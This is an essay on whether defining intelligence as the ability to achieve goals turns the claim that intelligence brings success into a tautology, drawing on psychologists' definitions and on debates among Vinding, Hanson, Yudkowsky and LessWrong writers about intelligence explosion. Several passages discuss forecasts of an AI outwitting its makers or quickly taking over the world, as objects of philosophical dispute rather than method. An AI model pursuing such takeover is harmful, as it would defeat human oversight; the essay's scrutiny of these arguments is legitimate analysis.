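# Whether defining intelligence as goal achievement makes claims about its effects informative

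## The question and the two kinds of definition

The sentence "a more intelligent agent achieves its goals better" can be a remark about the meaning of a word or a claim about the world, depending on what the speaker means by "intelligent". (An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a computer program.) If "intelligent" means "good at achieving goals", the sentence means only that an agent that is better at achieving goals is better at achieving goals, which is undeniable but teaches us nothing about agents. If "intelligent" means "good at reasoning, learning and prediction", the sentence links these abilities to success, and it might be false. Strong reasoners might do no better than weak ones, or might do better only in the classroom.

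The claim that greater intelligence improves goal achievement, here called the effect claim, is a premise in many arguments about how powerful an advanced AI system could become. Schools and employers also rely on it when they select people by test score. Whether the claim is informative depends first on how intelligence is defined.

### The broad definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology have in common. They found an individual dealing with an external environment, some notion of success (which implies a goal) and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "environments" to cover situations, tasks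 and problems, and they leave open which goals the agent has.

This definition is broad because it equates intelligence with a general ability to achieve goals, whatever produces that ability. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. They chose this approach because they wanted a single measure for people, dogs, robots and prediction programs, and a list of abilities modelled on the human mind would fit most of these badly. Memory and mental arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a machine.

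Legg and Hutter later turned their one-line definition into a mathematical measure, and researchers still use it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from it and treats its link between intelligence and performance in decision making as an advantage.

Psychologists also use broad definitions. Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines "successful intelligence" as a person's skill in attaining whatever they want in life, within their society and culture. Sternberg later observed, in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), that psychologists typically define intelligence as adaptation to the environment or in related terms. "Adaptation" is a looser word than "goal achievement", but it too describes a result without specifying what causes it.

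### Narrow definitions and the two surveys of experts

A narrow definition equates intelligence with a set of cognitive abilities, specified without reference to success in life or the world. Two surveys contain many examples, one of fourteen leading investigators, published in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1921, and one of twenty-four experts, published as a book by Sternberg and Douglas Detterman in 1986. Most of the 1921 contributors equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities, as Urbina and Dillon recount in *Intelligence* (2024). Lewis Terman, who had adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, chose abstract thinking. H. Woodrow chose "the capacity to acquire capacity". By Woodrow's definition, a six-year-old can be highly intelligent and still fail at nearly everything an ordinary adult manages.

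Other contributors in 1921 leaned towards the broad kind. Sternberg and Karami (2021), in *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, list S. S. Colvin, R. Pintner and L. L. Thurstone among those who saw adaptation to the environment as the purpose of intelligence. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, report that learning and adaptation remained important in 1986 and that the main new theme was metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. Views of intelligence varied so much by then that Sternberg and Detterman used fifty-five categories to sort twenty-four definitions. One contributor, Anne Anastasi, located intelligence in behaviour rather than in the individual.

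In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman gave a reason for preferring the narrow kind of definition. He repeated Ernst Meumann's complaint that William Stern's definition of intelligence, "general adaptability to the new problems and conditions of life", offers no way to judge the value of different kinds of adaptation. Legg and Hutter run into the same difficulty when they discuss tests for animals. They remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Terman accepted Meumann's remedy, which was to find out what life demands of intelligence and then analyse the mental functions that meet those demands.

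Boring gave the narrowest definition two years later in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), writing that "intelligence is what the tests test". Sternberg and Karami object that this is circular, because the tests are supposed to measure something, and Boring defines that something as whatever they measure. The objection is fair, but the circularity only makes "more intelligent people do better on intelligence tests" true by definition. It leaves open whether they do better at anything else. Boring himself mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low. He saw no paradox, because they had the knowledge and skill that surgery requires, and had presumably acquired it later than faster colleagues would have.

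*Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports that a definition with a longer list of abilities has found widespread though not unanimous agreement since the mid-1990s. It describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. This definition is mostly narrow, though "solving problems" already implies some success. Many psychologists also use a statistical definition, based on the general factor in test scores.

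Some definitions are harder to place. Thurstone's, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, changes kind within a few pages. He began with three components: the capacity to hold back an instinctive response, the capacity to rework that response in imagination, and the will to carry the result into action "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". The third component includes success. Yet he went on to describe a man with considerable powers of inhibition and analysis who is "socially quite ineffective" because he lacks drive. This man is intelligent by the first two components but much less so by all three. Thurstone's closing summary mentions only the first two, so it allows an intelligent person to fail.

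### Tautologies, empirical claims and dispositions

A tautology is true by the meaning of its words, so no observation could count against it. An example is "the faster of two runners over a mile finishes the mile in less time". An empirical claim is one that observation could show to be false, such as "the runner with the longer legs finishes the mile in less time". An empirical claim can still be almost certain. For example, people die without water, but we learned this by observation, not from the meaning of the word "water".

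Intelligence on the broad definition resembles a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Solubility, for example, is the tendency to dissolve in a liquid, and a lump of sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. Similarly, an agent could have a general ability to achieve goals before anyone gives it a goal, although Legg and Hutter point out that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

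Statements about dispositions can be tautologies, such as "soluble things dissolve", or empirical claims, such as "this white powder is soluble", which can be tested with a glass of water. Likewise, under the broad definition of intelligence, "intelligent agents achieve their goals" is a tautology, but "this program is intelligent" is an empirical claim. Statements about intelligence in the broad sense can therefore be informative. The problem arises only when someone calls an agent intelligent and then presents its success at achieving goals as a further fact.

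The same text can contain both kinds of statement. Comparing their definition with the experts' list, Legg and Hutter write that people who lacked any one of the listed capacities would clearly be less able to deal with such a wide range of environments. This is a claim about the effects of reasoning, planning and the other listed capacities, and is not part of their definition. One could imagine evidence against it, such as a person or machine that plans badly but copes just as well by some other means.

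### What a definition is good for if it predicts nothing

Doctors might define a fever as a body temperature above 38 °C. A nurse with a thermometer can use this definition to sort patients into two groups, although the definition alone doesn't predict anything about them. Doctors can then discover that fever in the days after an operation is often a sign of infection. This discovery is empirical, but nobody could have made or checked it without first agreeing on what counts as a fever.

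Boring defended his definition on this ground. He called it narrow and "the only point of departure for a rigorous discussion of the tests", to be extended as observation allowed. Researchers would extend it through correlation, by giving many people an intelligence test, measuring some other capacity in the same people, and seeing how closely the two sets of results agreed. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), an exchange with Haier and Sternberg, James Flynn similarly argued that scientists need measured concepts to verify whether IQ scores predict school achievement and the like.

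The method works only if the two measurements are kept separate, and Terman and Thurstone already disagreed in 1921 about how strictly to do this. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921) warned against adding to an intelligence scale every kind of item that raises its correlation with some outside mark of success. He thought this could pervert the test as a measure of intelligence. Thurstone wrote that nobody needs to measure pure intelligence for administrative purposes, and that predictions probably improve if the test also picks up other relevant traits. Each was right for his own purpose. An employer who wants to know who will sell the most insurance should follow Thurstone. But a test that includes ambition and charm because they help to sell insurance can no longer show that thinking ability helps to sell it.

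The psychologists Son and Hausman (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Special Issue Introduction*. They separate cognitive abilities, such as remembering words and making deductions, from what intelligence "gets us" as learners, employees or friends. Researchers can then ask how much of these benefits comes from those abilities.

### Six statements in one sentence

"A more intelligent agent achieves its goals better" can express at least six different statements:

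- (a) Whatever is better at achieving goals achieves them better.
- (b) Past success at a task predicts success at the same kind of task.
- (c) Past success at a task predicts success at different kinds of task.
- (d) Cognitive ability raises success when resources are equal.
- (e) Cognitive ability raises success by a large amount.
- (f) Cognitive ability goes on raising success beyond the human range.

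Only (a) is a tautology. A person could deny any of the other five claims without misusing a word, and the later sections test them. These five claims are largely independent, so evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Statements (b) and (c) concern a record of success and what one may infer from it. A chess player who won most of her games last year will probably win most of them this year, though she might have been lucky in her opponents. Whether she will also run a business well is a different question. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike drew this distinction in 1921 with the example of a twelve-year-old boy who takes a set of standard tests. Thorndike expected the score to predict rather accurately how the boy copes with book-learning, less accurately how well he thinks about the machine he tends or the crops he grows, and perhaps less accurately still how he deals with people.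 He also noted that the best of a thousand children at multiplying two-digit numbers in their head will not be the best at verbal puzzles.

Statement (d) needs the condition about resources (money, tools, information, helpers) because these also bring success and often go together with ability. Sternberg and Karami give the example of health. Researchers report that people with higher IQs are healthier, but poor people's lack of access to good medical care in some countries may partly explain the correlation. Bodily advantages cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Thorndike suggested that a great scholar's achievement may be due in part to eye muscles that make reading a pastime. Under the broad definition, the eye muscles count towards the scholar's intelligence because they help produce the ability, whereas under a narrow one they are a rival explanation of the success that an investigator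 has to rule out.

An effect can be real and still too small to matter, which is why (e) is separate from (d). Even a known correlation can be misread. Boring took a correlation of 60 percent between test scores and some other capacity to mean that the capacity is 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. Statisticians today would usually square the figure and say the scores account for 36 percent of the variation.

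Statement (f) is the one that arguments about superintelligent AI depend on, but it cannot be stated in terms of ordinary test scores. An IQ, as Legg and Hutter point out, always places a person relative to a larger group of people, whereas some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Anyone who asserts (f) therefore needs a scale of cognitive ability that extends beyond the cleverest human, and evidence about how success changes further along it.

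## The critics' dilemma: empty on one definition, unproven on the other

Some writers who doubt forecasts about superintelligent AI think the forecasts owe much of their force to an unclear word. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who works on how to reduce suffering, wrote a book about that word, *Reflections on Intelligence* (2017), and published part of it online as *When Machines Improve Machines*. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view by way of a parody. Neither of them numbered the steps of his argument, but their case against the effect claim runs roughly as follows:

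1. In "greater intelligence improves goal achievement", the word "intelligence" means either a general ability to achieve goals or a set of cognitive abilities.
2. If it means a general ability to achieve goals, the sentence is a tautology and tells us nothing about what any person or machine will achieve.
3. If it means a set of cognitive abilities, the sentence is an empirical claim. It could be false, or true only in some domains, or true but unimportant, and anyone who asserts it needs evidence.
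4. So on neither meaning is the sentence both informative and true by definition.
5. Many people are nevertheless as sure of the informative claim as if it were true by definition, because they slide between the two meanings.

Anyone who accepts step 1 has to accept steps 2 to 4, but step 5 describes how people reason and may be true of only some authors. The argument doesn't imply that the effect claim is false. Vinding himself says that IQ differences clearly matter in many contexts.

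Writers can easily end up with the tautology without noticing. As *On Intelligence* (2025) points out, accounts of intelligence have always included some criterion of success, such as grasping the truth, constructing theories or adapting, and "intelligence" then means the ability to produce whatever the criterion requires. Lukas Gloor, in an essay urging altruists to prioritise AI, adopted Legg and Hutter's definition as the relevant one, on the grounds that the agents best able to achieve their goals, all things considered, are the most likely to shape the future. This is very nearly true by definition, because an agent that wants to shape the future and is better than everyone else at getting what it wants, all things considered, is the most likely to succeed.

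In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a paragraph-by-paragraph critique of Gloor's essay, Vinding describes the slide in step 5 as a kind of "motte and bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that better machine cognition will increase all our abilities, and the safer one is "I defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals". Vinding doesn't object to the definition, provided the speaker makes clear how far it is from IQ or raw cognitive power. A possible example of the slide is Intelligence Explosion's *playing taboo with intelligence*, which gives Legg and Hutter's definition and then immediately credits this kind of intelligence with letting humans dominate other species.

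Gloor partly answered this by, in effect, denying step 1. He observed that people often use "intelligence" to mean only brainpower or thinking speed, but he also takes it to include rationality, so a person with a high IQ who is overconfident or lacks willpower may not count as very intelligent overall. This suggests an intermediate definition, wider than test scores but still about the mind. Vinding welcomed the distinction but thought it much too small a step, because it still concerns only what happens inside one head or computer and leaves out culture and technology. The intermediate definition also shares a drawback with the test for insurance sellers that included ambition and charm, since willpower is included largely because it helps people succeed.

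### "The only advantage we have over lions"

Vinding's best-known example comes from a conversation between Gloor and Tobias Baumann, another researcher concerned with reducing suffering, about the statement "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." On the broad definition, the statement would be true but uninformative, since it would mean that we get our way against lions only because we are better at getting our way. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), Vinding took "intelligence" to mean cognitive abilities and argued that the statement was then too simple, because a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from a lion, however well it could think.

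On his account, humans do have an unusual set of tools: an upright walk, vocal cords, hands capable of fine work, and a brain that can acquire culture. Over time, these allowed people to build a culture, which produced more tools. Our advantage over lions is mostly that we don't have to go near them, and getting close can still be fatal, however sophisticated our culture has become.

The limbless head shows that cognitive ability isn't enough by itself, but not that limbs give humans an advantage over lions, which have stronger ones. A better test would swap one thing at a time. A human mind in a lion's body could plan an ambush but couldn't tie a knot or sharpen a stone, while a lion's mind in a human body would be slow and weak and would soon die. Either swap removes the human advantage, so the advantage depends on mind and body together, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage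 each contributed. This refutes the word "only" in the original statement, but it isn't enough to support Vinding's further remark that the brain's part in our rise was "quite a modest one" relative to the credit it gets.

One of the two speakers in the conversation offered a more careful version of the statement, suggesting that a large threshold separates humans from animals such as lions and chimpanzees, and that a species above it can gain all the benefits of culture. This version accepts the narrow definition and makes an empirical claim about it, as step 3 requires. Vinding answered that people above the supposed threshold gain very different benefits, often because of traits unrelated to intelligence in any usual sense, such as good looks or an attractive voice. He also doubted that there is a single scale on which to place the threshold, since some mathematical geniuses are socially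 inept and chimpanzees outdo humans at some cognitive tasks.

His point about looks doesn't count against the threshold claim, which concerns what a creature needs to take part in culture at all and allows for many differences among those who do. His point about the scale is stronger, and it also applies to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, meaning systems that far exceed people in restricted applications and fall far below them elsewhere. We can't clearly say whether such a system is above or below the human threshold until someone specifies which abilities the threshold involves.

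A threshold would be a problem for people who want to extend the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to AI. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* sets out the usual analogy. Humans resemble chimpanzees but are substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on earth while chimpanzees do not. AI systems much smarter than humans would have a similar advantage over us. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, replied that the human lead in understanding and technology is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice, because it came with symbolic language and a culture that accumulates. If those account for the lead, then our success shows what happened when one species acquired them, and a machine that reasons better than we do would not be acquiring them for the first time. It might still gain a great deal from reasoning better, but the history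 of chimpanzees and humans would be poor evidence of how much.

Defenders of the effect claim reply by pointing to human brains. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. (The site accompanies a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence.) The article adds that something related to our brains lets us do such things, whatever philosophers and scientists decide about the nature of intelligence.

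This reply avoids the tautology because it relies on an organ and a record of achievement, not on any definition. The evidence for it is also better than the prize count alone. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, among human speech and tools, have not learned chemistry, so access to culture cannot fully explain human achievement. Neither can the brain, since people who lived thirty thousand years ago had brains about as large as ours and did no chemistry. Vinding, who calls the brain necessary for our purposes but insufficient for virtually all of them, could accept both facts. Neither comparison shows how much more an agent would achieve with still greater cognitive ability, which remains in dispute.

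Yudkowsky has proposed evidence that bears on the claim under the narrow definition. In *New report*, which announced a technical paper on what he called intelligence explosion microeconomics, he asked for work on cognitive intelligence as distinct from general technological acceleration. He then suggested how to interpret the growth of our ancestors' brains. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so evolution should enlarge the brain only while the extra tissue leads to more surviving offspring overall. If brains kept growing, the benefit of each addition to brain size was presumably rising, perhaps because the wiring was improving. Yudkowsky warned that the growth doesn't directly show how intelligence increases with brain size.

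The inference addresses the right question, the return on additional cognitive capacity, but it has two weaknesses as support for the effect claim. First, reproductive fitness is only one measure of success, and a trait that helps an animal leave descendants need not help it achieve goals in general. Second, a larger brain may have increased fitness because there was more and more culture to learn, in which case the rising return came from brains and tools together, much as Vinding would say.

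### Cognitive abilities as tools among other tools

In the conversation, one speaker reported that Vinding seemed to think humans do impressive things only because of tools, so innate differences in intelligence don't matter much. Vinding agreed about the tools but rejected the claim about innate differences. He wrote that people do everything because of tools, and that cognitive abilities are tools too. RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, which built many different brain structures, also tools. "I think it's tools all the way down", he wrote, and he was willing to be called an "intelligence eliminativist", someone who believes the word "intelligence" doesn't refer to any special thing. He would therefore drop the word and say that the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools, including the human brain.

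This view challenges the idea that intelligence directs everything else. If reasoning is one tool among many, the tools all shape and limit one another. For example, better materials lead to better ways of harvesting energy, which lead to better knowledge and then to better materials again, in a loop that no single factor controls.

Vinding illustrates the limits in his critique of Gloor by supposing that everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster, and no more energy would be available. People might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics permits, so their efficiency could double only once or twice. People could build more power plants, but how many would depend on the technology and energy they already had. He makes a similar point about software in *When Machines Improve Machines*,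 where he argues that even with a million times as many programmers, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit progress.

The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that raising cognitive ability immediately raises every other ability. It is weaker evidence about how much people would gain in the long run. Energy efficiency limits how far a car travels on a litre of fuel, but curing a disease or settling a dispute may depend mostly on knowing what to do. Vinding also notes that the computing power devoted to cognitive tasks has grown exponentially for decades, while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or slowed a little. This is evidence about the size of the effect, but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how fast economies would have grown without computers.

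One speaker in the conversation countered that tools "amplify how far you can get by being more intelligent than the competition". On this view, a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as society's technology advances, because a clever newcomer has more to work with. The speaker allowed that the disagreement with Vinding might be mostly semantic. But it is partly empirical, because the speaker is using "intelligence" in the narrow sense, as Vinding remarked, and making a claim about how cognitive ability combines with tools.

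Whether the claim holds depends on how tools combine with ability. Suppose two people have cognitive abilities of 2 and 3, and each achieves their ability multiplied by the quality of their tools. With tools of quality 1 they achieve 2 and 3, and with tools of quality 10 they achieve 20 and 30. The gap grows from 1 to 10, although the abler person still achieves 1.5 times as much. If the tool instead adds 10 to each person's result, they achieve 12 and 13, so the gap is still 1 and the abler person achieves only about 8% more. Both patterns exist. Being a better scientist probably makes more difference in a laboratory than in an empty shed, whereas a rifle protects a dull hunter from a lion about as well as it protects a brilliant one.

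Vinding gave reasons for doubting that advanced technology favours a takeover. The newcomer's competitors would have the advanced tools too, the newcomer would have more technology to master, and society would have learned more about what AI can do and how to counter it. These are reasonable points, but he offered no measurements to support them, and the speaker offered none for the opposite view.

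A second defence in the same conversation runs into trouble with the definition. When someone suggested that human tools might be tailored to humans, the response was to ask what a tool tailored to inferior cognitive ability would look like, since the point of cognitive ability is to make the most of the tool-shaped parts of one's surroundings. This is sensible as an observation about what thinking is useful for, but if "cognitive ability" *means* skill at making the most of tools, then "agents with more cognitive ability make more of their tools" is again a tautology. Vinding replied that tools can suit different minds. An app that helps a mathematical genius with poor social skills would differ from one that helps a charming person who cannot do sums. He even imagined tools suited to lions, such as powerful armour that would have let them kill our ancestors in large numbers.

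Both sides also cited the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. One of the speakers observed that his accomplishments far exceeded anything possible with an average brain, and Vinding agreed. This supports the effect claim within mathematics. Vinding doubted whether it carries over to world domination. He thought von Neumann an unpromising candidate for that, and cited his reported eagerness to bomb the enemy today rather than tomorrow. The quotation doesn't prove much. Von Neumann advised the American government on weapons and sat on its Atomic Energy Commission, so his talents did bring him influence outside mathematics, though much less than elected politicians had with, presumably, far less mathematical ability.

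Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, keep the broad definition and reach a conclusion close to Vinding's. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that an agent will generally not perform as well when its context changes, where context includes the environment, other agents, and cultural products such as language and technology. They conclude that the disposition belongs to the agent and its context together. If they are right, the broad definition not only makes the effect claim a tautology but also limits what we can infer from an agent's success, because showing that an agent is intelligent in one context, such as when a program has a research laboratory behind it, does not show that it will be intelligent in another.

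### Hanson's theory of betterness

Hanson's 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" parodies a particular forecast. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a more intelligent machine, which could design a still more intelligent one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Hanson doubts a local version of this forecast, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him describing in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In that version, a single AI system and a small team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in the system's architecture, and improve rapidly from there.

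Hanson asked readers to imagine that somebody discovers a theory of betterness, which explains what makes anything better. The discoverer uses it to improve himself, including his skill at improving the theory, and after a few rounds he is so much better at business, politics and war that he can take over the world. Few people worry about this, because few expect one theory to cover good jokes, good investments and good sleep. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a theory of betterness. He told a critic that such theories might exist but were unlikely to add great power.

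The critic, a reader who wrote a reply, thought the comparison between intelligence and betterness absurd. No common mechanism could make a cup of tea, a car and a planet better, the critic argued, so a general theory of betterness would be meaningless. But the critic found it plausible that some mechanisms support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that improving them would improve intelligent performance in general.

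Whether the critic's objection succeeds depends on the definition of intelligence. It succeeds on the narrow definition, which concerns mechanisms of thought, because remembering, inferring and predicting could share mechanisms in a way that making tea and looking after a planet cannot. On the broad definition, the comparison is quite reasonable, because making good tea, building a good car and looking after a planet are all goals, and a general ability to achieve goals would have to cover them all. The critic avoids the tautology by using the narrow definition, but he then has to show that the shared mechanisms exist and that improving them leads to more success in the world. He asserts that the first claim is reasonable and barely discusses the second.

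Another reader pointed out that nobody needs a general theory to improve a mind that runs on a computer. One could add simulated neurons, see whether the system runs mazes better, and keep the changes that work. This is a good answer to the demand for a theory, since breeders improved cattle long before they understood genes. But selecting for maze performance guarantees only better maze performance, and one would have to test whether the improvement extends to other tasks.

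Hanson had earlier tried to supply evidence from history, in 2008 posts that open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another until the company can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to such a plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community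 of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and that this helps explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. This disagreement is about facts, and no definition will settle it. Engelbart's failure is a single case, and a limited one here, because his team improved the tools people think with but not their brains. It counts against expecting a sudden takeoff from a few good ideas about tools, but it did not test what would happen with a machine that could rewrite its own reasoning.

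Hanson has also argued using the broad definition. According to the description of the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he holds that firms are already superintelligences and that they improve only slowly. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam making the same point about Intel, which used its own chips to design faster chips, a direct feedback loop, but whose growth still slowed. A firm is superintelligent only if the word covers what thousands of people and machines achieve together, so the example is a fair objection to the claim that every superior goal-achiever will improve itself explosively. Someone who makes that claim only about a single system with superhuman reasoning can reply that Intel has never been one.

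In a chapter on AI, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon worried about machines superior to us in manufacturing, harvesting resources, scientific discovery, social charisma and strategic action. In his response, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in their text and found that the worry still applied. It matters little, he wrote, whether the greater capacity comes from intelligence or from raw physical power, so long as its owners have more of it than we do and hold different values. A person can therefore worry about powerful successors without accepting the effect claim in either sense, so the dilemma does not refute that worry. Muehlhauser and Salamon do rely on the effect claim when they predict that progress in AI will produce such successors, because manufacturing and harvesting resources take factories and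 mines as well as thought.

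## Whether an ability can explain the success that defines it

People use intelligence to explain past successes and to predict new ones. They say a general won his battles because he was intelligent, or that a future AI system will outwit its makers because it will be more intelligent than they are. If "intelligent" means "good at achieving goals", these explanations seem circular, because the success that needs explaining is also the speaker's reason for calling the agent intelligent.

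Molière mocked this kind of explanation in his 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*. In the closing scene, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers in mock Latin that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", and a chorus of doctors applauds. "Dormitive virtue" just means "power to cause sleep", so he has said only that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

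Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, applies the joke to intelligence. He notes that many definitions leave it unclear whether intelligence is observed behaviour or an inner capacity. This can tempt people to infer a capacity for behaving well from an agent's good behaviour, then cite that capacity as the cause of the behaviour. Bruiger thinks this explains little more than Molière's candidate did.

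The candidate's answer does have some content, though. Suppose a patient takes opium in a glass of wine late at night and falls asleep. The wine, the late hour or the patient's belief that the medicine would work might be responsible. Someone who attributes the sleep to opium's power to cause it rejects those three explanations, and should expect the same dose to make an unsuspecting patient drowsy at noon without any wine. That prediction could fail. The answer is funny because the examiners already know that opium causes sleep and want to know how, which the candidate doesn't explain.

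In the early 1800s the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine, the substance in opium that causes sleep. He first called it the *principium somniferum*, or sleep-inducing principle, and later named it after Morpheus, the god of dreams. The original name was no more informative than Molière's "dormitive virtue", but Sertürner had a substance he could weigh and give to animals. In the 1970s researchers found the brain receptors that morphine acts on.

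### Deleting the word "intelligence"

In 2012 Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, made a complaint like Bruiger's on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded. His post, *The Futility of Intelligence*, closely follows an essay in which Yudkowsky argued that "emergence" explains nothing, but replaces "emergence" with "intelligence". Kruel asked what anyone knows after hearing that a future AI's advantage will be its intelligence. He thought they gain a feeling of understanding but can't make any new predictions.

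XiXiDu suggested two exercises. The first is to delete the word "intelligence" and see whether anything is lost. A forecast that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world becomes a forecast that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world. The second is to replace "intelligence" with "magic", which produces the claim that superhuman magic lets a machine gain physical manipulators through the internet. XiXiDu thought the original and reworded sentences conveyed the same knowledge in each case.

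The result of the first exercise depends on which sentence is used. XiXiDu's example already specifies the method, so the word "intelligence" adds little. A commenter tried the exercise on the forecast that an AI will use its intelligence to take over the world in a way no human could foresee. Nearly all of the countless unforeseeable things an AI could do would be useless for taking over the world. The AI needs some way to find the few that would work, and the commenter wanted a name for it.

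Removing the word "intelligence" from an explanation of success can leave the explanation incomplete, even when the method is known. Mackintosh (1998), in *IQ and Human Intelligence*, recalls Homer's Odysseus, whose wooden horse won the Trojan War and whose contest with Ajax pitted brains against brawn. "The Greeks took Troy by hiding soldiers in a wooden horse" fully describes the method but does not explain why Odysseus thought of it and Ajax did not.

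Yvain, the pen name of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, replied by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out that it won because it had a head start, the other animals weren't trying or it cheated. Likewise, saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, overwhelming numbers and better technology as the reason. Yvain granted that the cheetah's muscles or the connections in Lee's brain could provide a deeper explanation, but he argued that people rarely need the deepest one. For example, people don't explain the First World War by starting with the electrons in the assassin's brain. He considered an explanation mysterious only when it explains something by something else on the same level.

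Yvain's comparison works well for the narrow definition and less well for the broad one. We can measure a cheetah's speed without a race by timing it alone. If "fast" meant only "tends to win races", then "the cheetah won because it is fast" would still rule out a fluke, but it would no longer distinguish a quick animal from one that trips its rivals. "Lee won because he was intelligent" has the same two readings. If it means that he reasoned well about terrain and supplies, it rules out everything on Yvain's list. If it means that he was good at winning, for whatever reason, then a larger army or better rifles could be part of the reason, and the explanation rules out only luck.

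In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, XiXiDu now allowed that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but said it was too vague for anyone to use in estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. He compared it to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ron Moore, a former writer for the series, the writers typed "tech" wherever they needed a solution to a plot problem, and science consultants filled in plausible words later.

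One reader thought the comparison unfair, because vague statements can still carry information. Someone who asks where their keys are and is told "your keys exist" learns that nobody has destroyed them, but still doesn't know where to look. XiXiDu was nevertheless right that ruling out other explanations doesn't show how large an advantage is. The cheetah's speed might have won it the race by a metre or by a hundred, and we need to measure the speeds to know which. Several readers had urged XiXiDu or his opponents to start from a more precise definition. Yvain argued that the advantage is large because dogs and chimpanzees would do so badly as generals, and a commenter replied that the returns to ability may diminish. Their dispute is about evidence on cognitive ability and has little to do with circular explanation.

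### A general who wins four even battles

The same commenter asked how anyone could tell a general's skill from his luck. An analyst can count soldiers and rifles and feed the numbers into a simulation. Tactical ability is harder to quantify, and the commenter could think of few ways to measure it besides having generals fight one another repeatedly, as chess players do.

The commenter imagined a general who wins four seemingly even battles in a row and declares himself a genius. If each battle is as unpredictable as a coin toss, an ordinary general has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. Out of 160 ordinary generals, about ten would do so, and each could offer an explanation for his wins afterwards.

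Yvain replied that four wins are still good evidence of skill. Suppose that before the first battle the general is equally likely to be skilled or ordinary, and that a skilled general always wins. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(skilled, given four wins) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/16) = 16/17,

or about 94%. Yvain's own figure was 93%, probably because he simply subtracted 1/16 from 1.

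This conclusion goes beyond the four wins because it also applies to the fifth battle. An ordinary general has a 50% chance of winning it. This general's chance is 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34, or about 97%. If he loses, he was not skilled in the sense used in Yvain's calculation. "He won because he is skilled" can therefore be informative even when his victories are the only evidence of his skill.

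The 94% depends heavily on the starting assumptions, as the commenter pointed out by asking how many generals are supposed to have this skill and whether any do. If only one general in a hundred is skilled, four wins raise the probability that a general is skilled from 1% to just 14%, and his chance of winning the fifth battle is 57%. If half of all generals are skilled but a skilled general wins three battles out of four, the probability of skill after four wins is about 84%.

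Selection makes the problem worse, because people rarely hear about the generals who lost. The commenter compared this to investment companies that start many funds, run them for a few years, advertise the ones with the best results and quietly close the rest. If a company starts 64 funds and each has an even chance of beating the market each year, about four will beat it four years in a row by chance.

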